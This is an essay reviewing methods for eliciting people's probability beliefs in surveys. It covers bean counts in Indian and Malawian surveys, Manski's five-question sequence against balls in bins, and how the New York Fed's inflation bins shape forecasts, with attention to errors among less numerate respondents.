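In field surveys in poorer countries, interviewers commonly hand people beans, balls or stones. A person shows how likely she thinks an event is by putting some of the beans on a plate. She gives a whole distribution by dividing them among intervals marked on a sheet of paper, as in a Distribution Builder with physical markers. Delavande, Giné and McKenzie reviewed this work in *Measuring subjective expectations in developing countries* (2011) and concluded that people can generally answer such questions and that their answers help to predict economic decisions. Economists still use this kind of data. For example, Arellano, Attanasio and colleagues use it to study incomes in India and Colombia in *Estimating flexible income processes from subjective expectations data* (2026).

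Delavande, Giné and McKenzie also ran an experiment in India, which *Touching beliefs* summarises. They varied the number of beans, the order of the questions about the minimum and maximum, and whether the researchers fixed the intervals in advance or built them from each person's minimum and maximum. The answers changed little, but they were most accurate with 20 beans and many fixed intervals.

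The best evidence on how well people follow the rules of probability comes from a later survey. Delavande, Lee and Menon (2017), in *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, analysed answers from 467 Indians aged 45 or over, nearly half of whom had no schooling. Interviewers gave each person ten beans and explained that one bean meant one chance in ten. They then asked how likely the person was to go to the market within two days, and within two weeks. The chance of going within two weeks can't be lower than the chance of going within two days, but 21% of people gave a lower answer for two weeks.

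In a large US survey that asks older people for the percent chance of living to various ages, about 23% make the equivalent mistake. The bean method compares well with this, although a trip to the market is easier to think about than one's own death. In Malawi, only 1.4% of a younger sample made the mistake with beans. The procedure may also matter. *Touching beliefs* notes that some interviewers leave the beans from the two-day question on the plate and ask people to adjust them for the two-week question, which makes the mistake harder to make.

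After an explanation, only 20 of 447 people still got the order wrong. But the interviewer had just told them to put down more beans for two weeks, so the improvement may show only that they followed the instruction. Some people may also have made the original mistake because they thought the second question was about another trip.

People had much more trouble with the rule that the chances of two opposite outcomes add up to 100%. When interviewers asked how likely they were to win a game of Ludo and how likely to lose it, only 35% used ten beans in total across the two answers.

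A tool with a fixed number of markers prevents this mistake, but it can also hide the confusion behind it. If a woman uses seven beans for winning and seven for losing, a researcher can see that something is wrong. If she instead has to divide ten beans between two plates, she may put five on each, and her answer will look coherent. She may believe that her chances are even, or she may have had no clear idea how beans relate to chances and split them equally because she had to put them somewhere.

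### Did the beans predict anything?

The survival answers in the Indian survey varied in sensible ways. People expected to live longer if they were younger, healthier or better educated. Those who gave themselves a higher chance of surviving the year were also more likely to have a bank loan, which Delavande and colleagues take as a sign of planning for the future. But the survey recorded the loans and the beliefs at the same time, so it doesn't show that the beliefs predicted later borrowing.

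In the United States, people's expectations of survival have predicted actual deaths. This supports asking people about their chances, but not using beans to do it, because the US survey asks for percentages.

These patterns show only that the answers contain some information about beliefs. Healthy people could put down more beans than unhealthy people even if everyone put down too few. The answers of Indians aged 45 to 64 were much more pessimistic than life tables justify, and it is hard to tell whether these people were mistaken about their health or put down fewer beans than their beliefs implied.

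Varying the wording of the question provides a better test. Interviewers asked a random half of the sample how likely they were to be alive in ten years and the other half how likely they were to have died by then. When the researchers converted both sets of answers into chances of survival, the averages differed by 11 percentage points. At least one wording must therefore have changed people's beliefs or produced answers that misrepresented them.

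### Manski's five questions

A graphical tool is not always better than words. Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021), in *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys*, compared five formats with about 3,600 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The most accurate was a sequence of spoken-style questions based on a 2009 book by the economist Charles Manski:

1. What is the most likely value?
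2. What is the lower end of a likely range?
3. What is the upper end?
4. What is the probability that the value is below your lower end?
5. What is the probability that it is above your upper end?

The other formats were a screen on which people placed 100 balls in bins, questions about the median and quartiles, and two versions of a question about the probability of falling below or above fixed values, such as 40% and 60%.

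The benchmark resembled the ping-pong experiment by Goldstein and Rothschild. Participants watched 100 results from imaginary local elections, each for about half a second, and then reported what they expected a party's vote share to be. The results came from one of four beta distributions, two symmetric and two lopsided. The researchers fitted an average belief for each format and measured its distance from the true distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

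KL = ∫ *p*(*x*) ln[*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] d*x*,

where *p* is the height of the true curve and *q* the height of the recorded one. It is zero when the curves are identical. A bell curve in the right place but one and a half times too wide scores about 0.13, as does one with the right width whose centre is half a standard deviation off.

Added up over the four distributions, the divergence was 0.28 for Manski's questions, 0.65 for the quartiles, 0.91 for the balls, and 1.31 and 1.48 for the two fixed-value formats. The fitted curves show where the differences came from. Each cell gives the mean and then the standard deviation, in percentage points of the vote:

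| True distribution | Manski's questions | Quartiles | Balls in bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 4.5 | 51, 5.1 | 50, 5.1 | 50, 5.9 |
| 50, 6.4 | 51, 9.7 | 50, 5.4 | 50, 9.4 |
| 67, 4.9 | 67, 6.1 | 64, 5.4 | 60, 7.2 |
| 67, 7.0 | 64, 8.5 | 63, 5.1 | 62, 10.4 |

Placing balls in bins worked about as well as Manski's questions when the results centred on 50%. It worked much worse when they centred on 67%, mainly because people put the balls in bins that were too low. The bins ran from 25 to 85%, so the layout may have led people to place balls towards the middle, at 55%. Manski's questions can't have this effect because they don't show people a scale.

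Some of the extra width recorded for the balls comes from the way the researchers averaged. Their model treats differences between people as random error around a shared curve for the verbal formats, but it fits one curve to everybody's balls together, so those differences add to the width. If each person reports a standard deviation of 5 points, and the centres of their distributions also differ with a standard deviation of 5, the pooled balls will have a standard deviation of about 7.

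In an online appendix, Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2020) fitted a separate curve to each person's answers, and the gap between the two formats nearly closed, with a median divergence of 0.25 for Manski's questions and 0.30 for the balls. The balls were clearly better for both symmetric distributions (0.10 against 0.25, and 0.13 against 0.36), tied for one of the lopsided distributions, and were far worse for the other (0.99 against 0.15). The researchers had to leave out people whose answers were too inconsistent to fit, such as those who put their lower quartile above their median. Nobody can make that mistake with balls, so the exclusions probably make some of the verbal formats look better than they are.

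Survey researchers therefore have good reason to use Manski's questions to estimate a group's average belief about a lopsided quantity, but less reason to use them to find out what one person thinks.

Leemann and colleagues also asked 500 people what share of the vote Donald Trump would win in 2020. The fitted belief had a standard deviation of 5.4 points with Manski's questions, 13.1 with the balls and 16 to 18 with the fixed values. The researchers consider all but the first much too wide, given how US elections usually turn out. But members of the public may really be that unsure, so the narrowest result isn't necessarily the closest to what they believe.

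*Eliciting Expectations* (2024), by contrast, gave participants a known distribution of percentage changes, such as investment returns, and found that building a full distribution produced more accurate averages and spreads than direct questions did. Spreads calculated from confidence intervals were unreliable. This doesn't quite contradict the election experiment, because the researcher chooses the probability for an ordinary confidence interval, whereas Manski's sequence lets people pick a range and then say how likely they think the value is to fall outside it.

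That makes the sequence easy to combine with a drawn range. The woman with the dementia slider has already answered the first three questions by typing 23% and setting the handles at 15% and 33%. If she then gives a 10% chance of a lower value and a 30% chance of a higher one, the software can calculate that her range has 60% coverage, not 95%, and that her belief leans upwards. However, she has to state two probabilities, which the slider was meant to avoid.

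### How bins shape inflation forecasts

Central banks need to know what households expect prices to do, and most of them ask people how likely they think different ranges of inflation, called bins, are. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offers ten bins, from deflation of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more, and people type a percentage for each. Half of the bins are for deflation, and the narrowest are around zero.

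*On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* (Boctor, Coibion and colleagues, 2024) compares three inflation forecasts that the same US households made in November 2020. The households filled in the New York bins, gave a single number, and named a low, a medium and a high scenario with a probability for each. After an adjustment for extreme answers, average expected inflation was 2.5% with the bins, 3.6% with the single number and 4.1% with the scenarios. The standard deviation of a person's distribution averaged 4.0 points with the bins and 1.4 points with the scenarios.

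The researchers also rounded the scenarios to the nearest bins and compared the lowest and highest values that each person gave any probability. The lowest values matched for about 14% of people, the highest for about 36%, and both for fewer than 5%.

About 30% of people put some probability in every bin, including deflation of more than 12%, which the United States last had in 1921. Hu and Simmons found similar padding. With these bins, padding can shift the average as well as widen the distribution. Suppose a man is sure that inflation will be between 2 and 4%, but feels he should put something in every bin. He gives 82% to that bin and 2% to each of the other nine. If the software spreads the probability evenly within each bin and ends the scale at -14% and 14%, his average falls from 3% to 2.4%. His standard deviation rises from 0.6 points to 3.8, and he appears to see a 10% chance of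 deflation.

The scenarios, by contrast, probably understate uncertainty. About a quarter of people effectively gave one value with complete certainty, and it is hard to believe that so many households were certain about the next year's inflation. The true spread of a typical person's belief may therefore lie between the two figures. The formats agreed better for unemployment, which suggests that some of the disagreement is specific to inflation. Many people may not have a clear idea of what an inflation rate is.

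Boctor and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Becker and others in which moving the centre of the scale or changing the size of the bins changed people's average forecast. This makes a survey hard to update. If a central bank keeps its old bins when inflation rises, many answers end up in the top bin, which has no upper limit. If the bank changes the bins, it can't easily tell whether the next change in the results came from people's expectations or from the new scale.

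### Point forecasts and people's own distributions

If a woman forecasts 6% inflation but her bins have an average of 2%, the two answers may not represent the same belief. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues looked for such conflicts in two online surveys, one of 811 people in the UK in 2023 and one of 4,018 in the US in 2024. These are the correlations between a person's single forecast and the average of the distribution they gave:

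| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| New York bins | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Bins centred on the person's own forecast | 0.85 | not tested |
| Choices between two ranges | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The 0.85 is less impressive than it looks because if the software centres the bins on a person's forecast and the person fills them all equally, the average will match the forecast without adding any information. The choices don't produce this automatic match, although they start from a minimum and maximum the person named.

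The correlations show that the New York bins often rearrange people's forecasts, but they don't show how many people contradict themselves. Someone with a lopsided belief may forecast the most likely value rather than the average of their belief, so a small gap between the forecast and the average may be legitimate.

When the US respondents saw numbers calculated from their own answers, 60% of those who had made choices agreed with their median, compared with 58% of those who had filled in bins. The gap was wider for the probability of deflation, at 56% against 46%, and 42% of the people who had used bins thought the figure should be lower. The average probability of deflation was 17% with bins and 4% with choices. Bins therefore seem to distort the tail more than the middle, but even with choices, the better method, about two in five people disagreed with their own median.

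The researchers also gave some people professional forecasts to shift their expectations, and asked everyone whether it was a good time to buy durable goods, a home or a car. When the researchers measured expected inflation with choices, higher expected inflation made people more inclined to say yes to all three. When they used bins, the effects were often statistically insignificant and differed in direction. This is useful evidence that the choices record something people act on, but people who say it is a good time to buy a car may not buy one.

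Asking for a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value is closer to drawing a range, and it also looks promising. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues describe work by Pavlova (2025), who asked only for these three numbers about inflation and estimated a distribution from them. The resulting distributions showed less uncertainty and less expected deflation than those from the New York bins. The lower uncertainty may not be an improvement, though, because people often give ranges that are too narrow for the confidence they later express.

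The success of fixed intervals in the bean experiment could be consistent with these results, because fixed intervals can prompt people to consider both values they would have overlooked and values they had good reason to ignore. When prices are rising by 6% a year, a scale with half its bins below zero presents many values of the second kind.

### Are errors larger among less numerate people?

Schooling makes a modest difference in the Indian surveys. In the 2017 paper by Delavande and colleagues, 54% of the people who got the market question wrong had no schooling, compared with 46% of the whole sample. This implies an error rate of roughly 25% among people without schooling and 18% among the rest.

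In *Late-life psychiatric factors and life satisfaction are associated with cognitive errors*, Irshad, Padma Sri Lekha and colleagues (2024) analysed answers to the Ludo question from a much larger survey of 12,754 Indians aged 45 or over. Interviewers taught those who got it wrong that the beans for winning and losing should add up to ten, then asked again. 25% of people with no schooling still broke the rule, as did 20% of those with more than ten years of schooling. This difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. The gap between people with and without symptoms of depression was about the same size, so attention or motivation may matter as much as education.

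Years of schooling are only a rough guide to numeracy, and an unschooled trader may be excellent with numbers. Still, poor schooling is not the whole problem, because a fifth of the best-educated group couldn't or didn't apply a rule that an interviewer had just explained.

Everyone in these surveys answered using beans, so the surveys can't show whether beans narrow the gap in consistency between people with and without schooling. If 25% of the answers from people without schooling are inconsistent when they use beans, and 50% would be if they used percentages, beans help them a great deal, but if the figure for percentages would also be 25%, beans don't improve their consistency. A researcher would need to test both formats with both groups.

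*Touching beliefs* randomly assigned 300 Indian villagers, half of whom had at most a primary education, to state probabilities with beans or a touchscreen slider. They rated the slider easier than the beans for an average person in the area (2.3 against 3.4 on a ten-point scale of difficulty) and thought that people would be less likely to refuse a long survey that used it. But both methods were visual, and almost everyone answered every question with either one. The slider also recorded only single probabilities, and according to the paper, it probably would not suit whole distributions.

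The paper mentions an earlier web experiment in which people with less education than average had more trouble with sliders than with ordinary buttons. People using a two-handled slider alone on a website might have the same trouble. The villagers may have avoided it because they used a touchscreen, which doesn't require dragging with a mouse, and an interviewer could help them.

The US data on Manski's questions are of limited use here. They were about as accurate for people with less interest in politics as for those who were very interested, but interest in politics isn't a measure of numeracy, and about 60% of the participants had been to university.

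Differences in completion rates can also make a helpful format look harmful. Suppose half of 100 people are numerate and have an average error of 10 points with any format. With typed percentages, half of the less numerate people give up, and the rest have an average error of 20. The average over everyone who answers is 13.3. With a visual format, nobody gives up and the less numerate people's average error falls to 18, but the overall average rises to 14 because more of them answer. A difficult format can also look helpful if everyone who would have answered badly gives up.

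A fair test would therefore measure people's numeracy before assigning them a response format, and count how many drop out of each format. It could show everyone the same sample of election results, then ask some people to type percentages, some to place beans and some to draw a range. If the range narrows the gap in accuracy between more and less numerate people, it is helping the less numerate report what they saw. If it only keeps more of them in the survey, the sample of beliefs is more representative, but the beliefs are recorded no more accurately.
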